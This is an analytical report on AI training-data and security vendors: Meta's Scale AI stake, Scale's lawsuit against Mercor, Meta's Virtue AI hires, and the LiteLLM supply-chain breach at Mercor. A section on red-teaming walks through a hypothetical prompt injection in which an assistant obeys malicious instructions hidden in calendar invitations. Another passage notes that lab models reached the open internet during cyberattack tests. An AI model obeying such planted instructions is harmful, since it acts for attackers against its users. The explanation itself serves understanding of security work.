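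A leaked document is more credible when it agrees with other evidence. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described instruction guides for contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies. The internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. It is reasonable to treat those two aims as OpenAI's, since the company discussed its handling of the conversations with the reporter and publishes rules for how its models should behave in its *Model Spec* (2025). The aims are also the least surprising part of the leak, because OpenAI had already been under public pressure over ChatGPT's flattery. Outsiders could not have guessed the method, in which contractors first summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier chats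 in front of them.

Contractors can widen the gap further by ignoring the guidelines. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors lost their work on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do it. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which recounts the same investigation. Another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. This is one anonymous account, and reviewers may catch much of such work. Where they don't, the model learns something from the ratings that neither the lab nor the vendor wrote down, so a competitor would not find it even in a perfect copy of the guidelines.

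## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the customers who left

Meta, which competes with the big labs among Scale's clients, bought nearly half of the company in the same month as the problem with Scale's public links. Scale could close the links by changing a setting, but the problem Meta's stake created for clients had no such fix. A week after the deal was announced, Google was reportedly planning to leave and OpenAI had confirmed that it was leaving.

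### What Meta bought

On 8 June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was discussing an investment in Scale that could exceed $10 billion. Four days later, Meta announced that it was paying $14.3 billion for 49% of the company (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). The price valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its previous valuation. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) instead reports a payment of around $15 billion in cash, and Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, gives the figure as $14.35 billion.

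Scale planned to distribute proceeds to its shareholders, who also kept their shares, so the headline price of Meta's stake is a poor guide to how much cash Scale retained to fund its operations if customers left.

Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale in 2016, stepped down as chief executive to lead Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board. A few employees went with him, and Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Meta and Scale also agreed to do more business together. Before the signing, Semafor described the investment as partly an advance payment for data, but it also expected Wang to stay on as chief executive, so its account may not match the final terms.

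The deal's unusual structure may have had a legal purpose. *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the US Federal Trade Commission was already pursuing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and that a full takeover of Scale would have invited more scrutiny. The article compares the deal to Microsoft's with Inflection AI, Amazon's with Adept AI and Google's with Character.AI. Unlike those start-ups, which mainly built their own models, Scale worked on other companies' models, so its founder arrived at Meta with knowledge of Meta's competitors.

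Both sides seem to have expected some of those competitors to leave. Meta argued that its sales staff could more than make up for the lost business by selling Scale's services to other companies, according to Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*. One later-stage investor in Scale was less hopeful and told Newcomer the deal was essentially an exit.

### Votes and board papers

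A non-voting share gives its owner part of a company's value but no vote on how the company is run. A Scale spokesperson said that Meta would have no voting power, according to OODA Loop. In its quarterly report for the quarter ending June 2025, Meta also called its stake a non-voting minority stake and wrote that "we do not have significant influence over Scale AI's operations."

That sentence has an accounting purpose. Under US rules, an investor with significant influence over a company must generally report its share of the company's profits and losses. Meta instead recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment at cost, a figure it changes only if the stake loses value or a similar sale sets a new price. The rules treat a board seat, an exchange of managers and large dealings between two companies as possible signs of influence, and Meta employed a Scale director who had been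 Scale's chief executive until that month. Meta's statement is a judgment about its power over Scale's decisions, not about what its staff might learn about Scale's clients.

It is also unclear whether anyone can vote Meta's shares. One person familiar with the terms told Newcomer that Meta intended to transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously had voting control. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and a new investor owns 49, the founder has about 20% of the votes if the investor's shares carry none. If the investor gives him its votes, he has 59% and controls the company. Meta has no votes in either case, so the spokesperson's statement is consistent with both. Newcomer's account relies on a single unnamed source describing a plan, but if Meta carried it out, a senior Meta executive gained control of a company that held instructions from Meta's competitors.

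Wang's seat on Scale's board gives him information even without control of the company. Directors commonly see revenue from the largest customers, sales forecasts and plans for new services. If a board paper showed that a lab had tripled its spending on medical experts, for example, Wang could infer that the lab was working on a medical product without seeing a rubric.

Scale set out its safeguards on 18 June in a post titled *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). Wang would have the same role as any outside director, with no part in daily management or customer work. He would have to protect confidential information, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules included recusal, meaning that a director stays out of discussions in which he has a competing interest.

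Recusal works well for a decision such as a contract renewal with Google, because the conflict is obvious and Wang can leave the room. It works less well for a company-wide forecast, which a director needs to oversee the business but which may reveal what a large client is doing. Someone at Scale has to decide which pages to withhold from Wang. Lennon and Levinson do not say who, and Scale did not publish the rules with the post.

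Droege said in July 2025 that Meta would get no additional seat on the board, according to Tech Edition (2025). His statement was accurate but left out that a Meta executive now held the existing seat. A year later, Scale AI (2026) called Wang "Founder and Chairman of the Board." A chairman normally helps set the agenda and works closely with the chief executive, so the comparison with an ordinary outside director was now harder to defend. Scale did not explain in that announcement how its safeguards applied to a chairman.

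### What Scale's staff knew and what its files held

Wang had run Scale for nine years and probably knew a good deal about what its largest customers were ordering and why. His duty of confidentiality still applied at Meta, but recusal could only limit what he learned after June 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether his later decisions at Meta drew on what he remembered of Google's plans, and Wang himself might not always know. This knowledge does lose value over time, because a lab's priorities from the spring of 2025 would be a poor guide to its work a year later.

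At least one of the people who followed Wang to Meta had been closer to Scale's daily work. Ruben Mayer had spent about five years in total at Scale and had been its senior vice president for generative AI product and operations. According to *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025), he oversaw data operations teams at Meta, reported to Wang, and left after two months. Nobody in the article accuses him of disclosing anything, but his move shows why clients were uneasy, because he took his experience of their projects with him.

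Scale's clearest promise was about the files themselves. Lennon and Levinson wrote that Scale would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information, and that Meta would have the same protections and restrictions as other customers. They also wrote that Scale kept each customer's data "securely isolated within our systems." That may have been true of its main databases, but it was not true of the open Google Docs that came to light later that month, which Meta could have read without any rights as a shareholder.

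Accounts differ on whether Meta received better service. Droege said that Meta, a customer since 2019, would get no special treatment, according to South China Morning Post's *Scale AI CEO stresses start-up's independence after Meta deal* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Befriends Scale AI* says the deal gives Meta "priority access" to Scale's data operations. Even if it does, that would not entitle Meta to other clients' work, but it could make those clients wait while Scale's best physicists or programmers finished a job for Meta.

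Meta also had a financial reason to leave the files alone. Proof that it had taken a competitor's data from Scale would have driven away Scale's remaining customers, destroyed much of the value of Meta's stake, and exposed Meta to lawsuits. This reason is weaker if Meta mainly wanted Wang, as Nolan suggests, because it would have had what it paid for on the day he started. It is weakest for information passed on in conversation, which would be very hard to prove.

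### Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million on Scale's services in 2024, or 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google now planned to cut ties. It had held talks with several of Scale's competitors that week and wanted to move all its key contracts. Two of the sources said the structure of such contracts made a quick exit possible, so Google may not have needed to argue that Meta's non-voting 49% stake was a change of control.

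Google declined to comment to Reuters. Zeff and Temkin later wrote that Google and OpenAI had both said they would stop working with Scale, but the detailed account of Google's departure still comes from unnamed people. The exact date Google's last project ended is unknown.

OpenAI's public position seemed to change within a week. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris on 13 June that the company would continue to work with Scale as one of many vendors. She said that acquisitions were going to happen and that labs would slow innovation if they excluded each other's suppliers. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that by 19 June a spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI was phasing Scale out.

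The two statements conflict less than the headlines suggest. The spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment, and Reuters' sources had already said OpenAI decided to pull back several months earlier. A company that is winding down its work with a supplier still uses it for a time, and Friar may have wanted to avoid alarming other vendors. Still, anyone who heard her in Paris would reasonably have expected the relationship to last longer. OpenAI's departure cost Scale less than Google's because OpenAI had spent far less with Scale, which met only a small fraction of its data needs.

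Reuters reported that Microsoft was backing away from Scale and, citing one source, that xAI was looking to leave. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not reply. The reporting does not show whether either company stopped buying from Scale, how much it had been spending, or when any work ended.

### Why customers left

Reuters' five sources attributed the departures to fear of exposure. Labs often share their data and unreleased products with Scale, and they worried that Meta could learn their research priorities and technical plans. Google's behavior supports this account. Three sources said that it had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, yet it had still planned to raise its spending on Scale by a third in 2025. Customers don't usually spend more on a supplier whose quality they no longer trust. Google had already wanted to depend less on Scale, and the deal apparently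 turned that into a plan to leave.

OpenAI seems to have pulled back from Scale for different reasons. It told Bloomberg, Metz's outlet, that over the previous six to twelve months it had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could offer for models that reason through problems and carry out tasks. Scale had built its business on simpler labeling by a large, low-paid workforce and had only gradually added contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. OpenAI was turning to newer suppliers such as Mercor. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI also denied that the risk to its trade secrets had affected the decision. The denial is believable because the pullback began months before the deal. Still, OpenAI would have had reason to deny the fear even if it were real, since admitting it would suggest that its secrets had been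 at risk.

Meta was the one large lab with no reason to fear Scale's tie to Meta, so its choice of vendors is a useful comparison. Five people told Zeff and Temkin that TBD Labs, the core research unit in Wang's new division, was using other vendors, including Mercor and Surge, for its next models. Several said that researchers there considered Scale's data low quality and preferred its competitors. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems. Meta had also worked with both competitors before TBD Labs existed, and labs commonly use several vendors, so the arrangement didn't simply reflect a low opinion of Scale. (Meta later paused its work with Mercor after the data theft in 2026.) Still, if researchers at the company that had just paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale wanted to buy elsewhere, Scale would probably have lost some business even without a conflict of interest.

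Jackson suggests the open documents as another possible cause. They came to light too late to explain Google's plan or OpenAI's decision, but they may have influenced a customer that was still deciding, such as xAI.

Competitors, who stood to benefit, presented the episode as a lesson in neutrality. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of the vendor Turing, told Reuters that labs were realizing neutrality was "no longer optional." The head of Labelbox expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year, and Garrett Lord of Handshake said that demand had tripled overnight. Handshake's later growth gives Lord's claim some support. The company expected its new data business to reach an annual rate of nearly $100 million by the end of 2025, and the business had far outgrown that by 2026. But the whole market was growing quickly, so it is hard to say how much of Handshake's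 growth came from Scale's former customers.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters that many labs now wanted to hire their own data labelers to keep their data secure. Mercor also sold hiring technology that would help labs do this, so Foody had a commercial interest in the claim. Using in-house staff would avoid the risk of a vendor with ties to rivals, but few labs could keep every specialist busy.

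### Scale's business after the deal

On 18 June Droege told employees, customers and investors that the deal was "not a pivot or a winding down," according to Newsio (2025). Four weeks later Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its workforce, and ended its work with 500 contractors. It also cut its generative AI group, which handled training data for chatbots, from 16 teams to five.

Droege mainly blamed earlier decisions. In a memo to staff, he wrote that Scale had hired too fast for its data business, which had created too many layers of management and confusion about the group's mission, according to Mako. He also mentioned shifts in market demand and said he hoped the new structure would win back customers who had slowed their work with Scale. That last remark was the closest Scale came to publicly acknowledging that clients were leaving. Over-hiring and lost customers are compatible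 explanations, because a company that expects its revenue to more than double will hire for that growth and then have too many people when large clients withdraw.

In a September 2025 interview covered by Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), Droege described a move beyond data labeling into AI applications and services, with a focus on government. Scale had by then won a $99 million contract with the US Army. Government agencies and hospitals have little reason to worry that Meta will learn their model-training methods, so they were natural customers for a vendor tied to Meta.

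Scale continued that move when it chose Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. He took over on 10 August 2026. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) interpreted his appointment as a sign that Scale now saw itself as a supplier of AI to businesses. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Scale's applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. In its announcement, Scale still gave deSouza the task of "delivering the best data for AI labs." In December 2026, the company said that it was continuing to invest in that work while it cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps large AI companies improve their models, Livemint reported.

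Scale expects revenue of more than $1 billion in 2026, according to a Forbes figure repeated by Livemint. Its revenue was $870 million in 2024, and it once forecast $2 billion for 2025. The 2026 forecast would mean growth of perhaps 15% in two years, far less than Mercor's over the same period.

The departures of Google and OpenAI explain only part of Scale's shortfall of about $1 billion against its old forecast for the previous year. Google had planned to spend $200 million, and OpenAI spent far less than Google, so together they would have brought in well under $400 million. The rest of the shortfall must have come from other customers who left or spent less, from work that went to more specialized vendors, or from a forecast that was too optimistic. Business and government contracts have also supported Scale's revenue since then, so its sales to AI labs have probably done worse than its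 total sales.

### Does Scale still serve most leading labs?

Scale AI doesn't define "leading" or "powered by" in its home-page claim about 90% of model builders. Without Google and OpenAI, Scale could reach 90% only if its list of leading builders had at least 20 names. If Microsoft and xAI left as well, the list would need at least 40. Including smaller companies could make the list that long, but most readers would take "leading" model builders to mean a handful of famous labs.

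The customers Scale displays on the same page fit a broader definition. Meta is the only large chatbot developer among them. The others include the Mayo Clinic, BP, the robotics company Physical Intelligence and the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Labs often keep their vendors' names private, so a lab that isn't listed may still be a customer. "Powered by" could also refer to a single small project, or one that finished years ago.

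Scale's July 2026 press release made a more modest claim, that its data supports model development at "many of the major frontier labs." This is easier to believe, especially since the December job cuts came with a reference to Scale's "AI lab" customers. But Scale didn't name the labs, so outsiders can't check even this weaker claim.

### Whether client data reached Meta

No published evidence shows that Meta obtained confidential data about another lab through its stake in Scale. Customers feared that it could, according to Reuters' sources, but none of the reports on their departure includes an allegation that it did. Meta's researchers also showed little interest in Scale's own data, according to Zeff and Temkin's sources. A competitor's guidelines might have interested them more than additional labeled examples.

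The absence of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that there was a large transfer of files than to doubt that someone made a remark in a meeting at Meta. A large transfer would probably leave traces in Scale's systems and involve several people, any of whom might have told a journalist over the following 18 months. A remark would not, and Scale has not published any independent check of how it applied the recusal rules to Wang.

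Leaving Scale protected a customer's later projects, but not the information Wang and his colleagues already had. To limit that damage, a lab would have had to change its plans, which is expensive and may be pointless if nobody at Meta was using the information. Waiting for proof of misuse would have meant giving Scale new material in the meantime, which helps explain why a customer might leave within days of an announcement, before it had any sign of misuse.

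### Irregular and its investors

A vendor can be tied to one lab through a shared investor even if no lab owns its shares. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests how AI models behave in simulated cyberattacks, works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Israeli business newspaper Globes, in an article reproduced in Simplify's *Irregular*, reported that in September 2026 the company was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation from investors led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. Thrive led a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI in October 2024, but the size of its current holding in OpenAI is unconfirmed. Globes reported that Irregular's round was not yet final, and no source confirms that it has closed.

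Thrive's tie to Irregular is weaker than Meta's to Scale. Thrive doesn't build AI models and has no research team that could use a competitor's test results, and investors in a start-up usually receive financial reports rather than client files. Thrive could still have a conflict of interest, because it would profit if OpenAI did better than Anthropic, and a board seat at Irregular, if it received one, might let it see when Anthropic was buying more tests ahead of a release.

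Irregular's files are likely to be more sensitive than most of Scale's, because records of a model's attempts to break into computer systems show what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The labs appear willing to accept the risk. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that its work with leading labs had deepened even after configuration errors let the labs' models reach the open internet during tests. Nevo had an obvious interest in saying so during a funding round, but the labs may also find it harder to replace a specialist firm of 50 people than Google did to find another supplier of training data.

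## Staff who move to a competitor: the Mercor lawsuit and Virtue AI

In June 2025 Scale's clients had reason to worry about what Alexandr Wang and his colleagues would take with them to Meta. Scale made a similar complaint on 3 September 2025, when it sued its former manager Eugene Ling and his new employer, Mercor, in federal court in San Francisco, accusing them of stealing trade secrets. That dispute is about copied documents. Nobody reported any copying when Meta hired the founders of the AI security company Virtue AI in June 2026, but the founders had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and could remember what they had learned there.

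### Scale's allegations and the defendants' answers

Ling worked at Scale from 2019 to 2021 and again from 2023 to 2025, according to the LinkedIn profile that Combs (2025) cites in *Scale AI versus Mercor*. He was Scale's head of engagement management before he left for Mercor in August 2025. In its complaint, Scale alleges that in the weeks before he left, he downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Scale says many of them concerned a large client, which it calls only "Customer A".

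Claims Journal (2025) reports that Scale also alleges Ling met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale, and that other Mercor employees discussed Scale's strategies and products with him. Ling then allegedly approached Customer A on Mercor's behalf before leaving Scale. According to Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets*, Scale accuses him of arranging calls to pitch Mercor's services and try to win business worth "millions of dollars."

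Surya Midha, a co-founder of Mercor, answered that Ling had told the company about "old documents" in a personal Google Drive. Midha said Mercor had never opened them and was investigating. He also said Mercor had no interest in Scale's secrets because it deliberately ran its business differently. Ling wrote on social media that he had "never used" the files and had meant no harm, and he apologized to his new colleagues for the trouble.

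Both answers confirm that Ling still had Scale's documents after he left. The parties dispute why he had them and whether anyone at Mercor used them. Scale alleges that Ling shared them with his new employer, while Midha says that Mercor never looked at them. "Old documents" fits poorly with Scale's claim that Ling took them shortly before leaving, although he could have made new copies of old documents. Scale's download records and the dates in Ling's Drive should show when he made the copies.

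Midha did not address Customer A in his statement. Scale claims that Mercor's lawyer "conceded" before the suit that Ling was working on that client's account, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*. Scale's claim that Ling pitched for Mercor while on Scale's payroll doesn't depend on the files, because a manager who sells for a competitor may break his contract with his employer even if he copies nothing.

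Six days before Scale sued, Mercor offered to have Ling destroy the documents or to settle the matter in some other way. Scale's spokesperson objected that deleting them "would be destroying key evidence." The objection is reasonable, because the Drive account might show when Ling added each file and whether he shared it, and Scale would need those details to prove that anything reached Mercor. But Ling could still open the files as long as they stayed in the account. Companies in this position often have an independent specialist copy the whole account and store the copy securely before the employee deletes anything. It is unclear whether Scale and Mercor considered this.

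Scale asked the court to order the return of the documents, bar Mercor from using them, and award Scale damages and legal fees. Such an order could remove the files from Ling's Drive, but he would still remember a good deal about Customer A.

### Customer A's interest in the dispute

None of the reports on the lawsuit mentions guidelines, rubrics or red-team prompts among the documents. Scale describes the documents as customer strategies and other proprietary information that "amount to a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale," according to the complaint quoted by Law360. By this description, the main victim would be Scale rather than the labs whose models it helped to train.

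A vendor's strategy for a large client nevertheless contains information about the client. It might include which manager approves purchases, what the client pays for an hour of a chemist's time, and which kinds of data the client is likely to order next year. Customer A might not mind Mercor using such facts to serve it better, but it would object if they reached Mercor's teams for competing labs. Customer A also has no control over the lawsuit that will decide where the documents go.

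The client's identity is unconfirmed. It may have been OpenAI, which was turning from Scale to Mercor at the time, but several large customers were leaving Scale or looking at its competitors that summer.

### A new employer's liability

No ruling or settlement in the case, number 25-cv-07402, has come to light. In late May 2026, the case page on the legal news service Law360, *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025), listed only a story about the filing. This is weak evidence that the case was still open, since companies often settle quietly. Whether the case is open or settled, Scale's allegations remain unproven.

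A similar dispute in the same federal district shows how hard it can be to hold the new employer responsible. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers to obtain its trade secrets, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes her order: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." Lin accepted that xAI might have claims against some of the former employees. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed xAI's revised complaint on 15 June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets. She did not allow xAI to amend the complaint again.

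Scale also alleges in its complaint that Foody met Ling while Ling was still a Scale manager, and that Ling then pitched to Scale's client for Mercor. If so, Mercor was already benefiting from his divided loyalty before it hired him. That still wouldn't prove that Mercor asked for the documents or received them. Companies routinely meet people who work for their competitors, and a candidate may bring files that nobody requested. Ling's position is harder than Mercor's because he has admitted having the files, so a court could rule against him and still clear Mercor.

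### Meta hires the Virtue AI team, then lets it go

Virtue AI sold security tools to businesses, including automated red-teaming software, which generates and tries large numbers of attacks on a model, and guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs while it runs. According to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), the company had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST, the US government's standards body.

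In June 2026, three of Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of the team. Meta didn't disclose the terms. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the division, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's research lab, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*. Meta had hired the founders and team of another start-up, Dreamer, in March. When a company hires a team instead of buying the firm, the client contracts and files can stay with the old company while the people who did the work leave. Whether Virtue's files stayed with it is not public.

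On 2 October a Meta spokesperson told Gold that the company was letting the Virtue recruits go because of clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* lists all three founders among those who left.

None of the coverage alleges that Virtue's staff misused client information, and nothing in Meta's explanation suggests a dispute over confidentiality. However, no public statement has come to light about whether Virtue deleted its reports for earlier clients, whether Meta told the recruits to keep those clients' results confidential, or whether anyone warned OpenAI and Anthropic before the move. Scale, by contrast, published a list of safeguards within a week of its deal with Meta. Virtue and Meta may have had equally good rules and kept them private, as companies often do with the terms of security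 work.

How much confidential information is at risk also depends on what Virtue did for the two labs, which the reports do not describe. If its staff tested unreleased models with some of the safeguards switched off, they would have learned things that no outsider could. They would have learned much less confidential information if they only ran their tools against public chatbots or collaborated on research.

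### What red-teamers remember

People forget most of what they read at work, so memory is a poor way to take an 83-page set of guidelines or a hundred strategy documents to a competitor. Red-team findings are easier to remember because many can be stated in a sentence. Suppose a tester discovers that a lab's AI assistant ignores a malicious instruction on a web page but obeys the same instruction in a calendar invitation. Even if her report ran to 40 pages of logs and variations, she could still explain the weakness a year later.

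A weakness like this is usually one of several related ones. The assistant treats some incoming text as if its user had written it, and she happened to notice this in the calendar. Even if the lab fixes the calendar, she knows to try shared documents and email signatures next, on that lab's model or any other.

Testers also remember methods. They learn from experience which attacks to try first, how many attempts to make before giving up, and how to tell a real failure from a harmless answer that looks bad. In automated testing, much of this knowledge goes into the software, which may rank attacks by how often they worked on earlier clients' systems. A tester who rebuilt such a ranking from memory for a new employer would be using several clients' results, probably without being able to say which client each result came from.

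A tester may also know how clients respond to bad news. She may know that one lab retrains its model after a serious finding while another only adds a filter, that a lab took two months to deal with a fault it had called urgent, or which weaknesses a lab's managers decided to accept. A competitor couldn't learn this by testing the lab's public products, and it may stay accurate for longer than knowledge of any single weakness, because a company's habits can outlast several models.

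### What they may use in a new job

People may generally take their skills and public information to a new employer, but not a former client's confidential information. In principle, that includes information they remember but never copied. California largely refuses to enforce terms that forbid people to work for a competitor, so companies there generally have to rely on this rule after someone has moved. Li, Song and Koyejo are academics as well as founders and have published research on AI security, so Meta could have read many of their methods without hiring them.

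The rule is harder to apply to some uses of the invented calendar fault. If the tester told her new colleagues that a named competitor's assistant follows instructions in calendar invitations, she would clearly be disclosing a client's secret. If she only checked her new employer's assistant for the same fault, she might still be using something she learned in confidence, but most people would call it experience. The check would protect the new employer's users and do little harm to her old client. It is also roughly what a lab hopes for when it hires a security team. In an internal memo about the Virtue hires, Meta described keeping its AI products "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as foundational.

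Letting such knowledge spread benefits the public, since users of every chatbot are safer if all labs test for known classes of attack. But a lab that expects its testers to join a competitor in a few months has a reason to show them less. If labs did this, testers would miss more problems, so freer movement of testers could make the next round of tests worse.

In her June ruling for OpenAI, Lin found that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports. The ruling covers only the employer's conduct and does not free the recruit to reveal a former client's secrets. But an interviewer may ask an innocent general question, such as "What usually goes wrong with agents?", and the most useful honest answer may come from a confidential test.

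### Copied files and remembered weaknesses

Copying files usually leaves a record. xAI alleges that Li, the engineer in its dispute with OpenAI, copied files to his own devices on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later. xAI found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. The files could have been shared during those 17 days, but after the review xAI knew what to demand back. It also alleges that Li admitted at a meeting on 14 August that he had taken documents, and that later checks of his devices found more.

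Copied files can also be discovered by accident. An engineer left the car-parts maker Valeo for Nvidia in 2021, while the two companies were working on a project for Mercedes-Benz. During a video call, Valeo employees recognized a word-for-word copy of their own source code. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025) reports that the companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial was due to begin.

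An employee who takes information only in memory leaves no download log or matching text. If a tester described the calendar fault to a new colleague, the client would probably never find out. Even if the new employer's assistant then became resistant to calendar attacks, that would not prove a leak, because security teams at all the labs look for similar faults and the company's engineers could have found the problem themselves. Proof is difficult even when somebody has taken files. The law firm Beck Reed Riden writes in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that one of the thorniest questions in such cases is how xAI could ever have shown that OpenAI actually used a stolen secret.

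The remedies differ too. A court can order Ling to hand over his documents and have someone check that he did. It can also order a tester not to reveal what she remembers, but it has little means of checking whether she obeys. Barring her from the new job would be more effective, but judges are reluctant to do that. In February 2026 a judge agreed with the software company Palantir that three former employees had probably broken confidentiality and non-solicitation agreements when they founded the start-up Percepta. He still let them keep working there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Gets Partial Win in Fight With Ex-Workers at AI Startup* (2026).

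Meta's decision to let the Virtue team go also doesn't erase anything the recruits told their colleagues there between June and October, and they may now take some knowledge of Meta's own weaknesses to their next employer. An earlier client can still make a former tester's knowledge of a weakness useless by fixing it, even without knowing who remembers it. But if the tester knows how slowly the client fixes things, the client can make that knowledge outdated only by getting faster.

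## The theft of data from Mercor, 2026

Mercor had data stolen less than seven months after Scale sued it over copied documents. In late March 2026, attackers put malicious code into the open-source software LiteLLM and harvested passwords and keys from computers that installed it. Mercor has confirmed that this attack led to a breach at the company. It has said much less about what the intruders took, and most of the published figures come from Lapsus$, the extortion group that claimed responsibility for the theft.

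### How the attackers reached Mercor

The attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans code for security weaknesses. LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the system didn't require a known version of Trivy and kept the passwords for publishing LiteLLM in the same environment. A tampered copy of Trivy could therefore read those passwords and pass them on.

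A hacking group known as TeamPCP used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download Python code. LiteLLM's own source code stayed clean, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud-service keys and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers. The second version ran every time Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

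The first malicious version went online on 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives the date as 27 March, as does an early lawsuit it describes. LiteLLM's account is more reliable because the company has its own release records, and the security firm Integrity360 also gives 24 March. The later date may come from a mix-up, since on 27 March researchers disclosed a similar attack on another package and LiteLLM posted an update about the attack on its own.

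Sources disagree on how long the versions stayed online. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. In that timeline, outside researchers noticed the malware only at 11:48, when a bug in it crashed their system. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the software before 16:00 that day to check whether they are affected, so relying on the 40-minute figure would be unwise.

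Even 40 minutes was long enough to reach many companies. The Next Web reports 97 million downloads of LiteLLM a month, or about 90,000 in an average 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older, safe versions, because careful developers "pin" their software to an exact version instead of automatically accepting new ones. But another program can also install LiteLLM in the background. Mercor has not explained how it installed a malicious version, so it is unclear whether the company was careless or relied on other software whose developers were.

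Mercor hasn't explained how the intruders moved from stolen credentials to its data either. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that they used a stolen login for the company's VPN, a private connection that lets staff reach internal systems from outside. The report fits what the cloud security firm Wiz found at other victims, where TeamPCP tested which stolen keys still worked and began exploring the cloud systems within 24 hours.

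### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

On 31 March, Mercor became the first company to publicly acknowledge a breach in the TeamPCP campaign. It called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, and said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and that outside forensics experts were investigating. It did not answer specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

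By July Mercor had said that an internal investigation found "very limited" effects on customer and contractor data, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Mercor can examine its own logs, which gives its statement some weight, but it was seeking investors at the time and has not published the investigation. "Very limited" is also ambiguous. If the thieves took a single folder, the effect on Mercor's data as a whole would be small, but the effect on the client whose rubrics were in that folder might be large.

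Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen far more, about 4 terabytes in total, made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that the group claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes" on its website, so either the claim grew or different reporters saw different parts of it.

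The claim that the breach exposed 4 terabytes of data rests on the word of the extortionists, Lapsus$. Nolan and Hartman both attribute the figure to the group, although The Next Web writes that Mercor itself found it. Lawyers have since repeated the figure in a complaint against Mercor, citing press reports.

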